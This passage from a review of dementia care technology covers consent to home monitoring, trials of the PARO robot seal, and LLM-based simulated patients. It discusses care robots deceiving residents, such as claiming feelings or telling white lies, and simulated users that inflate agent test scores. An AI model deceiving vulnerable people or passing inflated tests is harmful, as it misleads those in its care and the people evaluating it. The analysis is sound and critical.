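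The bracelet was the most popular, partly because the wearer has nothing to learn. People hoped it would let them shop or walk alone. Many rejected constant tracking, though, and some people with dementia said they would accept more risk in return for privacy. Several carers preferred more safety and less privacy. Mr Schwarz, who has dementia, predicted that a family who had told a man not to go to the lake would know every time he went and reproach him afterwards.

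The emotion camera made most people uneasy. One carer, Ms Lehmann, liked the idea of a warning before a quarrel, because quarrels hurt long after they end. Another, Ms Schneider, thought it would be terrible if somebody came to calm you down at the first sign of anger, and compared it to drugging people. Her objection applies to any agitation detector. A woman who shouts because a stranger is undressing her has good reason to, and software that records her anger only as a symptom will direct attention to the anger instead of its cause.

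Views on the dressing aids were mostly critical, though some carers thought a man might accept a suggestion from a hanger more readily than from a relative. Many interviewees would accept help with the order in which to put clothes on but found it patronising for a machine to choose the clothes. Some people with dementia found the talking DRESS screen frightening, and one man called such a device a toy. Ms Mayer doubted that it would help her mother, who would probably put on her underwear and go back to bed, convinced she had five hours to spare.

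These are opinions about comic strips, mostly from people in the early stage of dementia, and several could imagine the devices being useful only to someone more severely affected. But the interviews show that families and the person with dementia can want different things from the same device. Monitoring may also be less patronising than frequent phone calls. Some carers in the work–care interviews rang to check so often that they risked straining the relationship, and a few liked being able to check briefly by camera instead. Others thought a camera would be too invasive.

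### Consent to being monitored

A person with dementia may still be able to consent. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which applies in England and Wales, capacity is specific to the decision and the time. The person has to understand the relevant information, remember it for long enough, weigh it up and communicate a choice. A man who can no longer manage his pension may be able to decide whether he wants a sensor in his bedroom, especially if someone explains it in the morning, when he is at his best.

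*Assistive technologies for people with dementia* (Bennett, McDonald and colleagues, 2017) explains that the United Nations disability convention favours supporting people to make their own decisions over having others decide for them. The convention also protects their privacy wherever they live, so moving into a care home does not give others permission to install a camera.

If a person lacks the capacity to consent, British researchers ask a relative or friend, known as a consultee, whether the person would want to take part. If there is no suitable relative or friend, a professional can act as consultee. Most people with severe dementia entered the studies above this way. In Sampson and colleagues' trial, only one of the 63 patients gave their own consent. Outside research, a son or daughter in England has no automatic legal power to agree to monitoring on a parent's behalf. Unless the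 parent has appointed them to make such decisions, whoever arranges the monitoring must show that it is in the parent's best interests.

Decisions about assistive technology are easier when the person is asked early. Bennett and colleagues cite the legal scholar Karen Eltis, who argues that people should make these decisions when they receive the diagnosis. A person could record, for example, that they would accept a door sensor but never a camera in the bathroom. These wishes are valuable evidence, but nobody can foresee every device or how it will feel to live with one.

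Permission at the start is therefore not enough. Someone who can't give legal consent can still go along with monitoring or object to it, which researchers call assent or dissent. The Minder studies enrolled people without capacity only if they seemed willing, and MinderCare reassesses capacity throughout. It also lets people choose the sleep mat alone. But a person who cannot explain an objection will express it by pulling off a wristband, or by unplugging a box or shouting at it, any of which can look like a technical fault.

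### The covered sensor

A widow with moderate dementia lives alone. After a neighbour found her in the street one night, her daughter agreed to motion sensors in the hall and living room. The daughter now keeps finding a tea towel over the living room sensor, and each time she removes it, it is back by her next visit.

Monitoring teams are not well prepared to see covering or unplugging a sensor as a refusal. Bafaloukou and colleagues assumed that gaps in their data came from equipment failures and were unrelated to agitation, which would be wrong if people covered or unplugged sensors because they were upset. MinderCare's original plan listed "devices being moved or unplugged" among its technical and human problems. In *Home Health System Deployment Experience for Geriatric Care Remote Monitoring* (2026), researchers placed a note beside a sensor in the home of an 84-year-old woman with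 dementia that explained what it was and asked her not to unplug it. They later checked the sensors for "tampering". The note was considerate, because a strange box on the wall can be alarming, but it left her no acceptable way to refuse the sensor.

The daughter should first find out why her mother covers the sensor with a towel. Her mother may dislike the blinking light, in which case a different model would solve the problem. She may think the sensor is a camera. Or she may cover it only when visitors come, which would suggest embarrassment.

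Next, someone other than the daughter should explain the sensor to the mother at a good time of day and assess whether she can make this decision. If she can, and she says no, the sensor comes down, even if her daughter has agreed to it. If she can't, covering it with a towel is still evidence of what she wants. Repeated covering should count as refusal unless there is a better explanation, and the daughter's agreement does not override it. The daughter can help by explaining what her mother used to think, such as whether she would have put up with almost anything to stay in her own home or had always hated being watched.

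The device also has to match the risk. The danger here is that she walks out at night, and a sensor on the front door can detect that without monitoring her in her living room. It is therefore sensible to remove the living-room sensor, fit the door sensor if she tolerates it, and arrange for someone to answer its alerts at night. After two weeks, the family and the care team can see whether she is calmer and whether they have missed anything important.

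Overriding her refusal could be justified if the danger were serious, no gentler measure worked and the team set a date to reconsider. Hiding a smaller sensor behind a picture frame would be much harder to defend, even if it produced perfect data, because it would take away the only way she has found to say no.

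## Companion robots: trial results and the argument over deception

COACH's main trial had six residents, and DRESS has no published trial with people who have dementia. Companion robots have been studied much more. In *Care Robots as Emerging Health Technologies*, Kim and Jeon (2026) found 34 randomised trials of robots that people interact with socially, 14 of them in older people with dementia or milder cognitive impairment. They pooled results for seven outcomes, but the ability to wash, dress, eat or use the toilet was not among them.

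These trials can therefore show whether people with dementia accept a machine and feel better around it. They provide only indirect evidence about daily activities. A calmer person may be easier to help with washing, for instance, but testing that would require a separate trial.

### PARO in Japanese group homes

PARO, the robotic seal, is 57 cm long and weighs 2.55 kg. When someone strokes it or talks to it, it moves its flippers, tilts its head, blinks and makes seal noises. *Increasing efficiency and well-being?*, a systematic review, describes a basic model of emotions that lets PARO display states such as happiness, anger and sleepiness. It can learn its name and gradually behaves more affectionately towards the people who use it. It cannot crawl, so it stays where someone puts it.

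Much of the earlier research took place in clinics or involved health professionals. Inoue, Kono and colleagues (2026), in *A Randomized Trial Using PARO with Minimal Caregiver Involvement on Older Adults*, tested whether PARO, a robotic seal, helps with little staff involvement. Care workers in six group homes put it on a table in the day room for an hour after lunch and announced "PARO is here". They stepped in only to help people reach it or to stop anyone keeping it to themselves. There was one seal for every four or five participants.

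The team randomly assigned whole homes to one or three PARO sessions a week for a month. The analysis covered 85 residents, 53 in the once-weekly group and 32 in the three-times-weekly group. Because every home used PARO, the trial only compares more sessions with fewer.

The chief care worker scored each resident on 12 kinds of symptom, including agitation, anxiety and apathy, and rated how much each kind burdened carers. Lower scores are better.

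| | Once a week: before, after | Three times a week: before, after | Difference in change (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity of symptoms (0 to 36) | 8.53, 8.75 | 5.44, 3.69 | −1.98 (−4.10 to 0.15) |
| Burden on carers (0 to 60) | 9.49, 10.0 | 5.81, 3.03 | −3.29 (−6.26 to −0.32) |

*From Inoue and colleagues.*

The difference in burden is statistically significant (p = 0.030), but the difference in severity is not (p = 0.068). The differences are about 0.46 and 0.36 of the standard deviation of the starting scores, respectively, which would be a modest but useful benefit if it were real.

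There are several reasons to doubt that it is. The occupational therapists who supervised the scoring did not know which group a home was in, but the care workers who made the judgements must have known how often the seal was used. With only six homes, a new staff member or the departure of one disruptive resident could shift many scores. The pandemic also stopped the trial early, with far fewer than the 147 participants planned. Inoue and colleagues think a larger sample could have confirmed the effect on severity, but it could also have shown no effect.

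In the once-weekly homes, both scores got slightly worse. Perhaps an hour a week does nothing, or perhaps symptoms were getting worse everywhere and PARO slowed the decline. Telling these explanations apart would have required a group without PARO. One of the researchers, Takanori Shibata, developed PARO, but he took no part in choosing the homes or in collecting or analysing the data.

### One review finds little, another finds a lot

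Kim and Jeon expressed every result as Hedges' g, the difference between the robot and comparison groups divided by the standard deviation and corrected for small samples. A positive g favours the robot, and 0.2 is conventionally small, 0.5 moderate and 0.8 large. They rated the certainty of the evidence with GRADE, a standard system that runs from high to very low.

| Outcome | Trials | g (95% confidence interval) | 95% prediction interval | Certainty |
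|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuropsychiatric symptoms | 6 | 0.44 (0.03 to 0.84) | −0.42 to 1.30 | Low |
| Agitation | 4 | 0.32 (−0.07 to 0.71) | −0.26 to 0.89 | Very low |
| Depression | 7 | 0.20 (−0.08 to 0.49) | −0.36 to 0.76 | Very low |
| Quality of life | 5 | 0.15 (−0.41 to 0.71) | −0.86 to 1.16 | Very low |
| Cognitive function | 4 | 0.18 (−0.62 to 0.98) | −1.11 to 1.47 | Very low |
| Stress and pain | 6 | 0.53 (−0.48 to 1.53) | −1.57 to 2.62 | Very low |
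| Social and communication skills | 5 | 0.45 (−0.52 to 1.42) | −1.66 to 2.56 | Very low |

*From Kim and Jeon.*

The confidence interval describes the average effect across trials. A care home manager needs the prediction interval, which estimates the effect in a new setting and is wider because effects differ from place to place:

g ± t √(τ² + SE²)

Here SE is the standard error of the average, τ² is the variance between trials, and t is a multiplier that depends on the number of trials. For neuropsychiatric symptoms, this gives 0.44 ± 2.57 × √(0.088 + 0.025), or −0.42 to 1.30. A home that buys a robot might see a large benefit, no change or a moderate worsening.

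Even the one significant result is fragile, because it loses significance if any one of five of the six trials is left out. In the abstract for one of those five, Petersen and colleagues report that anxiety and depression scores increased in the PARO group, yet they conclude that stress and anxiety fell. Kim and Jeon took the numbers as improvements, which is probably right, but the opposite reading would mean that PARO made people worse. The agitation row is also weaker support than it looks, because three of its four trials contributed the same scores to the row above.

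The last two rows are barely relevant to dementia. All five trials of social skills involved autistic children, and most of the trials of stress and pain also involved children, some of whom were having a needle put in.

Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026) reach a much more positive conclusion in *Artificial intelligence-enabled social robots for facilitating social interactions in patients with dementia*. They count 15 of the 16 studies they reviewed as showing that robots improve social interaction. Seven of the studies tested PARO and two tested inexpensive robotic pets (Joy for All cats and dogs), rather than the robots with language models that the title might suggest.

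The two reviews disagree mainly because they count different things. Nine of Wang and colleagues' 16 studies had no comparison group and only measured people before and after. Wang and colleagues did not pool the results, so a tiny study counts as much as a large one. The most striking figure in their discussion, a rise from 1.5 to 10.3 conversations with other residents, comes from a study of two women over four days. Wang and colleagues also often count interaction with the robot as social interaction, as with one study whose main result was that people stared at the robot.

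Both reviews include a British trial that gave care homes Joy for All pets for four months, but their findings differ because they looked at different outcomes. Kim and Jeon report that it had the largest effect on neuropsychiatric symptoms of any trial in their review (g = 1.05). Wang and colleagues looked at its communication scores and report that it was the only one of the 16 studies without a significant benefit.

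The reviews agree that many people with dementia enjoy these robots while using them. *Socially Assistive Robots for Community-Dwelling Individuals With Mild Cognitive Impairment and Dementia* (Ndurue, Jao and Akudugu, 2025) also found better engagement and pleasure in 15 studies of people living in the community, but no clear gain in memory and mixed results for agitation and quality of life.

It is unclear who benefits most from companion robots. Bradley and colleagues describe a PARO study in which people with milder impairment and less agitation gained more. That study's researchers advised against using PARO with very agitated people. But in a Norwegian trial that Kim and Jeon cover, only residents with severe dementia had a better quality of life.

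### "No adverse events"

Inoue and colleagues report in a single sentence that neither group experienced harm or unintended effects. They do not define harm or explain how staff were meant to notice and record it, so the finding could mean that no harm occurred or that nobody looked for it. Seven residents dropped out, and the paper does not say why.

Even if staff had looked carefully for harm, the trial was too small to rule out infrequent harm. If the chance of harm in one session is p, the chance of seeing none in n sessions is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit for p of about 3/n. The 85 residents had at most about 600 individual sessions, so the true rate could be as high as one in 200. That might be acceptable for a robotic seal that sits on a table. A toileting robot with the same rate of harm would injure someone who uses the toilet six times a day about once a month.

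The reviews do not supply the missing data on harm. Kim and Jeon collected data on adverse events but report no results for them, and Wang and colleagues do not list harm among the data they extracted. Some possible harms appear among the ordinary outcomes. *Effectiveness of Companion Robot Care for Dementia*, a 2021 meta-analysis, lists more wandering alongside more pleasure and better quality of life in a PARO pilot with 18 people. More walking could be a good sign, or it could lead to a fall. In another trial, a day-care group with PARO finished with a worse quality of life than its comparison group.

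Protocols for other trials show better ways to monitor for harm. *The TECH@HOME study, a technological intervention to reduce caregiver burden*, the protocol for a dementia technology trial, defines an adverse event as any unfavourable sign, symptom or disease that coincides with the intervention, whatever its cause, and gives falls as an example. The team planned to monitor actively for such events. *ROBot-assisted physical training of older patients during acUte hospitaliSaTion*, the protocol for a Danish trial of an exercise robot, lists expected minor harms, such as red skin and numb toes. Staff must stop the training if anything goes wrong and report serious events to the regulator.

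*Exercise and Motor Training in People with Parkinson's Disease* cites a review of strength training in older people, which found that trials were more likely to detect adverse events if they defined them clearly. In *Reporting of Adverse Events in Behavioral Intervention Trials*, Scerpella and colleagues (2019) recorded 126 adverse events among 250 pairs of people with dementia and their carers in a programme of tailored activities, but attributed none to the programme. Frail people often fall ill, so the lack of any reported events among 85 of them over a month suggests that staff reported only what they blamed on the robot seal.

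Haba, Miyashita and colleagues (2026), in *Nonverbal AI-Based Communication Robot for Staff in Disaster-Affected Care Facilities*, lent LOVOT, a 4.2 kg robot that moves around by itself, to care units in an earthquake-hit part of Japan. The trial mainly tested whether the robot improved staff wellbeing, and found that it did not. To measure safety, 49 staff rated collisions with the robot, falls or accidents it caused, and feeling unsafe around it on a five-point scale after each of two fortnights with it.

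Clients in the short-stay unit walk about more than those in the other units, and the staff's median rating for collisions there was 3 both times. The median for falls and accidents was 1, but in the second fortnight about a quarter of the unit's 12 staff gave a rating of 3 or more. Haba and colleagues nevertheless report no adverse events caused by the robot.

Both could be true if the collisions were harmless bumps. But we cannot tell from a rating of 3 how many collisions there were, or whether the robot hit a nurse's ankle or a resident's walking frame. A median also doesn't reflect rare events. If one member of staff had seen a resident break a hip, the median would still have been 1. The researchers found no significant difference in ratings between the two fortnights, but the robot was there both times, so this cannot show that it was safe. Nobody asked the residents. A log of each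 collision, with who was involved and what happened next, would have been far more useful.

### Why a popular seal says little about the toilet

If PARO misinterprets being petted or mishears its name, it harmlessly blinks at the wrong moment. It doesn't decide whether someone needs help, so it cannot miss a need or raise a false alarm as COACH did.

A robot that guides someone to the toilet has to detect the need in time, assess whether the person is steady enough to stand, lead them at their pace, recognise a refusal and call a carer if their legs give way. Mood scores don't measure any of these abilities, and a resident who likes the robot could still fall on the way.

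The volunteers differ too. Inoue and colleagues excluded people who showed an aversion to PARO, which is sensible for an optional activity but not for a necessary one such as using the toilet.

Affection might even add to the danger, because people may trust a charming robot more than they should. As with COACH, those who follow a machine most readily are the ones its mistakes can hurt most. Sharkey and Sharkey (2021) argue, as part of their case against deceptive robots, that the way a robot looks and behaves can lead people to overestimate what it can do and so trust it when they shouldn't.

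The PARO trials provide evidence that many people with moderate or severe dementia will touch a machine and let it stay near them. They also show that researchers can run randomised trials in care homes, so the lack of such trials for dressing and feeding robots is harder to excuse.

### The Sparrows' argument

The best-known objection to companion robots comes from Sparrow and Sparrow (2006), in *In the hands of machines?*. It goes roughly like this:

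1. Robots cannot care about anyone. They can only imitate caring.
2. So people who feel cared for by a robot are mistaken about what it is.
3. What most people want is to be cared for, not just to believe that they are.
4. So the robot does not give them what they want, and anyone who uses it to create that belief wrongs them.

The false belief can be a feeling that the robot is pleased to see you, or an unconscious reaction to the way it moves, rather than a considered opinion that the seal is alive. For the third step, Sparrow and Sparrow borrow a thought experiment from the philosopher Robert Nozick. Most of us would refuse to swap our lives for a perfect simulation of a better one, because we want real friends rather than the experience of having them. They add that we have a duty to see the world as it is, though they consider failing to do so only a minor fault. They think deceiving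 someone for their own happiness is worse, because it treats the person as an object to be manipulated.

Sharkey and Sharkey (2012), in *Granny and the robots*, reply that this oversimplifies, and dispute the second step. People can know that a robot is a machine and play along, as they do at the theatre. The benefit may also come from other people, in which case nobody has to be deceived. Sharkey and Sharkey cite an 84-year-old man who talked much more to his children after he got a robotic dog, because it gave them all something to talk about.

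The reply that people are playing along is a good one for most old people, but it is weaker for those with dementia, because playing along means being able to stop, and some of them can't. Wei Qi Koh, a researcher interviewed for AusDoc's *‘Are we deliberately deceiving patients?’*, describes cases in which people thought a robotic pet had died when its battery ran out. A trial that counted only injuries would not record the grief caused by this false belief.

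Trials can help show how often the comfort depends on such a belief. An Australian trial with 415 residents compared PARO with a plush toy and with usual care. Wang and colleagues report that residents looked at and talked to PARO more than to the toy. But Inoue and colleagues summarise the same trial as finding less agitation whether PARO was switched on or off, and Kim and Jeon report no significant difference between PARO and usual care on the trial's main agitation scale. If a motionless seal soothes people about as well as a moving one, the illusion of life contributes little to the comfort. That would weaken both the Sparrows' objection and the case for buying the robot.

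### Who deceives, and whether comfort excuses it

The designer gives the seal its fur, blinking eyes and cries, and people are quick to see minds in machines whatever anyone intends. Carers still have a good deal of control over the impression the robot gives. They can truthfully introduce it as "the robot seal" instead of lying that "he's missed you". Staff in Inoue and colleagues' trial used a mixture of wording. They said "PARO is here", which could announce a visitor, but an hour later they said it was time to put PARO away, which is how people talk about an object.

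Sparrow and Sparrow argue that the wrong lies in the intention to deceive. In their later paper, Sharkey and Sharkey put more weight on harm, including harm caused by people who mean well, and propose legislation and a way to assess sensitive uses of robots in advance. Their approach seems more practical, because a care home can more easily check whether a resident is distressed or neglected than establish what a robot's designer intended.

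The comfort a robot seal gives may justify the false belief that it is alive. An hour with the seal, unlike Nozick's machine, does not take over a person's whole life. If a frightened woman stops crying because she has something warm to hold, her relief is real even if she is wrong about the seal. Sparrow and Sparrow accept that, other things being equal, it is better for people to be happy than sad. The third step of their argument is also least convincing for someone who can no longer keep in mind the question of whether the seal is alive. Her earlier views still matter, though. A retired surgeon who hated being talked down to might have found being given the seal humiliating, and *Granny and the robots* treats this risk of infantilising people as a separate concern.

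The objection is much stronger when the robot replaces people. *Granny and the robots* points out that someone in solitary confinement would benefit from a robot but far more from friendly company, so comparing a robot with no company at all overstates its value. The novelty can also wear off. The director of one Japanese care home said residents enjoyed a talking robot for about a month and then lost interest.

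Sparrow and Sparrow propose bringing together a representative group of older people, giving them time and access to experts on both sides, and asking whether they would want robots in these roles. The choice must include realistic alternatives, such as shorter visits from a human carer. The test is fair, and people in the early stage of dementia could take part, but those most likely to mistake a robot seal for a live animal could not.

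A simpler check for an individual is to tell them, in words they can follow, that the seal is a machine. If they go on stroking it happily, their comfort does not depend on being deceived. If the news upsets them, they probably believed it was alive, and carers should think carefully before either repeating the truth or encouraging the belief.

### Robots that talk

If PARO misleads people, it does so by squeaking and blinking, whereas a talking robot can say "I missed you", which is false. Sherry Turkle and colleagues, quoted in *Granny and the robots*, were already uneasy in 2006 about grandparents saying "I love you" to a robot that would say it back. Language models make such exchanges far more fluent, and their replies can also agree with a false belief about pills or the time of day.

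Robots that talk can also deceive people in a new way, by lying. *The use of deception in dementia-care robots* (2023) notes that human carers sometimes tell white lies to spare people distress, so a robot that fully imitated a human carer would occasionally lie too. According to the paper, opponents worry about over-dependence, lost human relationships and a weaker grip on reality. Defenders regard some deception as necessary and inevitable as robots become more human-like and therefore more acceptable and effective.

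The comparison with human carers supports the case for deception by robots less than it seems to. A daughter who tells her mother that her late husband is at work knows her mother, can see how she reacts and can change what she says. She also has to live with having said it. A robot may give the same answer forty times a day, including on the morning when the mother remembers the funeral and wants to talk about it. When the right answer is unclear, a robot can respond to the mother's feelings by asking her about him, without making any claim about where he is.

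A talking robot has one advantage over PARO because it can answer honestly when someone asks whether it is real. Developers could program it to do so and prevent it from claiming feelings it does not have. These safeguards matter most during care, when a false belief about a robot's feelings can put someone at physical risk. The mealtime robot Brian has already drawn sympathy by looking sad. If a robot tells a woman that it will be sad unless she gets up and comes to the bathroom, she could hurt herself by getting up on a bad hip to please it.

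## Behavioural data: simulated patients, personas and how to validate them

A push can mean different things. *DementiaCare-Bench* (Sheikholeslami, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who pushes a carer's hand away while getting dressed. If the carer has just reached for the person's arm without warning, the push is a startled reaction, and the carer should step back into view and explain before touching them again. If nothing set it off, pain is more likely, and the carer should stop and look for a cause.

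A camera that detects the push therefore supplies only part of the information a system needs. A full record would also include the person's stage of dementia, the activity and the step they had reached, what the carer did just before, how the carer responded and what happened next. Behavioural data means records like this, taken from real tasks. Designers who do not use such data have to guess, as COACH's designers did when they set its probabilities by hand.

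Even a crude collection of recordings would have to be large. Three stages of dementia, six basic activities, five steps in each activity and four kinds of action by the carer make 360 situations. Covering each situation with 30 people would take 10,800 recordings, and more would be needed to account for different types of dementia and for afternoons when a person's symptoms are worse.

### What researchers have filmed

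For *Nurturing Attentiveness*, Backhouse, Jeon and colleagues (2024) filmed 14 people with advanced dementia in England while family carers or care home staff helped them with tasks such as brushing their teeth, shaving and dressing. They divided the three hours of recordings into five-minute sections. The people with dementia refused care at some point in 32% of the sections, but mostly took an active part in 66%.

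One care home resident said "oh dear" when asked to brush their teeth. The carer handed over the toothbrush, mimed the action and confirmed that the resident was doing it right. The resident then brushed without further help. In a family home, a mother told her carer to be quick, let go of the toothbrush twice and said twice that she didn't want to. But she also held the brush for a moment and opened her mouth, so the carer kept trying. She grew angry and walked out after two minutes, before her teeth had been cleaned. A robot that treated an open mouth as consent would have made the same mistake as the carer.

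Lee, Lee and Park (2023), in *Caregiving Approaches to Resistive Behaviors Among Persons Living With Dementia*, analysed a larger set, 25 hours of video of 24 residents in four care facilities. They counted 544 episodes of resistance, about one every three minutes. In response, carers attended to the person in 34.4% of cases, concentrated on the task in 35.8% and did nothing in 29.8%.

Meals have the most footage of any activity. *Mealtime behaviors and food intake in older adults with dementia* (Liu, Lee and Suh, 2024) coded 9,424 resident behaviours, nearly half of them difficulties with chewing or swallowing, in 197 full meals. *Staff care approaches are associated with mealtime behaviors in older adults* (Lee and Liu, 2025) covered 241 meals. But the first set shows only 12 residents and the second only 17, most of them white men.

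Thousands of actions by a dozen people are worth less than they seem, because one person's actions resemble each other. If each person contributes m actions and the correlation between them is ρ, then n recorded actions carry about as much information as this many actions by different people:

n ÷ [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The 12 residents produced 9,424 behaviours, so m, the average per resident, is about 785. If we assume a correlation of 0.1 between behaviours by the same resident, the data are equivalent to about 119 independent observations. Filming the same residents for another year would hardly help, because at that correlation the equivalent number can never exceed 12 ÷ 0.1, or 120.

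There is also less data than the number of papers suggests. Liu, Perkhounkova and colleagues (2022), in *TEMPORAL RELATIONSHIPS OF PERSON- AND TASK-CENTERED DEMENTIA CARE AND MEALTIME BEHAVIORS*, studied 160 mealtime videos of 27 residents and 36 staff. Liu, Jao and colleagues (2023), in *Mealtime interactions between nursing home staff and residents with dementia*, report the same three numbers, so they almost certainly studied the same videos.

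Other datasets cover more people but do not record their care. *The Dem@Care Experiments and Datasets* (Karakostas, Briassouli and colleagues, 2017) describes video, sound and sensor data from 89 people, available to researchers who sign an agreement. Most of the participants with dementia had a mild form, because the team wanted people who could still manage daily activities. The Minder programme has published data on kitchen activity from 73 homes, which *A Markov Chain Model for Identifying Changes in Daily Activity Patterns* (2023) uses to study eating and drinking habits, but the kitchen sensors do not record speech.

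The best-known speech data is about 40 years old. *Beyond surface form* (2025) uses a popular set of transcripts in which 78 people with Alzheimer's disease and 78 without it describe the same picture. The University of Pittsburgh made the recordings between 1983 and 1988. *DementiaBank-Emotion* (Jeong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) adds emotion labels to speech by people with Alzheimer's disease. That may help a robot to recognise distress, although describing a picture is very different from a care situation such as refusing a bath.

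### Why there is so little data

Privacy rules out filming the activities where mistakes matter most. Backhouse and colleagues never filmed bathing or toileting, and they filmed people only when they were wearing at least their underwear. They can share anonymised transcripts but not the videos.

Consent is also difficult, because relatives or other substitutes usually have to give it, and cameras may film people other than the patients. A dementia unit in Toronto put 15 cameras in its corridors and shared rooms for a two-year study of 17 people. *Depth-Weighted Detection of Behaviours of Risk in People with Dementia using Cameras* (2024) reports that substitute decision-makers consented for all the participants, and staff consented in writing. The footage also shows other residents and visitors.

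Dangerous moments are rare even in footage chosen to include them. The Toronto team collected 600 days' worth of video, and *Privacy-Protecting Behaviours of Risk Detection in People with Dementia using Videos* (2022) tests its software on about nine hours of it, selected from around the times staff had reported agitation or aggression. Only 22.55 minutes of the selected footage, or 4%, show the behaviour. Falls and choking are even rarer, and no ethics committee would let researchers provoke them.

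People also differ in how they refuse. In Backhouse and colleagues' recordings, the most common refusal was a push in family homes and a spoken "no" in care homes. A system trained only on data from care homes could easily fail to recognise a push as a refusal.

But more people would take part than the size of these studies suggests. Backhouse and colleagues recruited from a larger study of 130 people with dementia, 42 of whom had opted in to filming. Relatives advised for those who could not consent. The pandemic stopped filming after 14 people had taken part. Nobody showed distress at being watched, although carers had picked activities that they thought the person wouldn't mind. With money and patience, researchers could collect much more data of this kind, at least on activities that don't involve undressing.

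### Actors in training films

Until then, developers rely on simulated patients, some of whom are actors. Sheikholeslami and colleagues cut 56 films made to train carers into 94 clips. Most of the films show the same incident twice, once with a common but unhelpful response from the carer and once with the response experts recommend. Language models wrote 2,023 multiple-choice questions about the clips, and the team used them to test 12 models that can process video.

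The best models scored about 85%, but most did no better with the video than without it, because they had learned enough about dementia care from text to guess the answers. On questions that required seeing events in order, accuracy was 17 percentage points lower on average. Stronger models are now available, so the scores will have risen, but the weakness matters for anyone who wants a system to tell whether a person pushed because they were startled or because they were in pain.

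The researchers designed 78% of the questions so that answering them would require seeing events in order. When they tested this by shuffling or removing the frames, only 35% actually required it. Most developers of such tests skip this check.

One of the paper's main findings is weaker than it sounds. The abstract reports that a leading model scored at chance when judging whether the carer had responded appropriately, but according to the detailed results, this was its score without the video, when it could only guess.

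### A simulated patient for daily activities

Gangaraju, Wung and colleagues (2026), in *An Interactive LLM-Based Simulator for Dementia-Related Activities of Daily Living*, built a website where the user plays the carer and OpenAI's GPT-5 mini plays a person with Alzheimer's disease. The user chooses the stage of the disease (early, middle or late), an activity, a care setting and how long the person has lived there.

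For every turn, the software sends the model a new prompt with the stage of dementia, the setting, the activity, the current and next steps, and the last few turns of the conversation. In the early stage, the person forgets recent things and struggles to find words. In the middle stage, they need step-by-step instructions and may be suspicious or refuse. In the late stage, they say little and mostly react to what the carer does. The model replies in one to three sentences, with any gestures in brackets. Because the prompt contains only recent turns, it may no longer include a refusal from early in the conversation.

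In one published example, about taking medicine, the simulated person is in the middle stage of dementia and has lived at home for more than a year. If the person asks what the pills are for, the software offers the carer four possible replies, each based on a different communication strategy. One reply might be to open the container, show today's pills and suggest sitting down with a glass of water first. Another might ask whether the person would rather hear the label read aloud or see the pills. If the carer sends the first reply, it goes into the next prompt, and the simulated person should react to it, perhaps by sitting down or by forgetting what the water is for. A simulated person in the late stage should respond to the same offer with a word or a gesture at most.

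Fourteen people tried the simulator in 18 sessions and rated 112 turns for realism on a scale of 1 to 5. The average rating at each turn was between about 3.5 and 4.0.

| Activity | Early stage | Middle stage | Late stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking medicine | 4.2 (2 sessions) | 3.80 (2) | 3.62 (1) |
| Brushing teeth | 4.00 (1) | 3.87 (2) | – |
| Eating | – | 3.29 (1) | 3.33 (2) |
| Toileting | – | 3.80 (1) | – |
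| Getting out of bed | – | – | 4.00 (1) |
| Walking or exercise | 3.00 (1) | – | – |

*Average realism scores from Gangaraju and colleagues, for combinations covering 14 of the 18 sessions.*

Each cell had only one or two sessions, so the differences may mostly reflect who did the rating. Gangaraju and colleagues call the raters dementia-care experts, but any willing adult could join. Twelve had doctorates and most said they were very familiar with ways of communicating in dementia care, but half reported no role in that care and only one was a family carer.

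The raters' comments are more useful than their scores. Raters commented on 20 turns, mostly ones they had marked down. Their most frequent complaint, on nine turns, was that the simulated person handled the task implausibly, for instance by planning several steps ahead at a stage of dementia when people cannot. Errors about the setting were less common but got the lowest scores, averaging 2.0. In one, a simulated person in assisted living kept their own medicines, which staff normally store centrally. Raters also said that some replies were too fluent or wrong for the stage, and that some people would need more prompting than the simulator allowed for.

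Raters found the simulated person too agreeable on five turns. This may be the most dangerous fault when testing a robot. Suppose a robot succeeds in 95% of five-minute sessions without a refusal and in 50% of sessions with one. If the simulated person refuses in 5% of sessions, the robot succeeds 93% of the time. If the person refuses in 32% of sessions, the rate Backhouse and colleagues recorded, it succeeds 81% of the time. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) found the same problem in tests of ordinary software assistants, where simulated users created an "easy mode" that inflated success rates.

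The simulator also collects the carers' replies, which could help to train a robot. In 61 of the 112 turns, participants wrote their own reply or edited a suggestion, partly because the suggestions were too wordy. But people typing at a desk have time to think of a good answer, and they might say something else while helping an angry parent brush their teeth.

### DemMA: movement, expression and voice

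As people with dementia lose language, a carer may have only a frown or a groan to interpret. *DemMA* (Song, Wu and colleagues, 2026) therefore presents a simulated patient whose replies are labelled with movement, facial expression and sound. The simulated patient can play nine profiles, including early and later Alzheimer's disease and dementia with Lewy bodies.

Song and colleagues used language models to write all of their model's training data, in five steps. The first step worked out which memories the person could still recall, the second planned the conversation, the third wrote the words, the fourth added labels such as "fidgeting" or "sighing", and the fifth rejected poor turns. They then trained one smaller model to do the whole job in a single pass, which makes it fast enough for live conversation.

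The training data consists of 2,709 software-generated dialogues of about six turns each. In them, the label for pushing the carer away appears 686 times and the label for groaning in pain 313 times. Song and colleagues did not compare these counts with how often people push or groan during real care.

Five dementia specialists rated DemMA, a patient simulator, 3.70 out of 5 for realism on average, and thought its main weakness was the match between its words and actions. Three language models scored it between 4.15 and 4.29. Song and colleagues conclude that language-model judges can rank simulators but score them too generously.

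Specialists and medical students could usually tell from a dialogue which type of dementia DemMA was playing. This suggests DemMA could be useful in teaching. But the team built each patient from clinical descriptions of that type, and the students had presumably learned from similar ones, so they would recognise the type even if real patients behaved differently.

Severity is hard to simulate too. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompt*, had a language model write contrasting examples of impaired and healthy patients, because real transcripts are scarce. They then measured the average difference between the model's internal states for the two. Adding this difference, v, to the internal state h makes a reply sound more impaired. For each word or part of a word, t, the software adds it with probability s:

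h′ₜ = hₜ + zₜv, where zₜ is 1 with probability s and 0 otherwise

At s = 0.3, the push affects about three words in ten, so lapses come and go. Raising s makes the simulated patient more impaired, but Zhang and colleagues note that s does not translate directly into an MMSE score. A robot that copes with a simulated patient at s = 0.3 may therefore not cope with someone who has mild dementia.

### MEMOR-E: perfect scores against invented people

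MEMOR-E is a four-legged robot with a tablet on its head, designed to give reminders and play memory games. Smaili, Sadikoglu and Senanayake (*MEMOR-E*, 2026) used transcripts from 235 people with Alzheimer's disease. The transcripts come from the same Pittsburgh collection as the picture descriptions and cover language tests, not daily activities.

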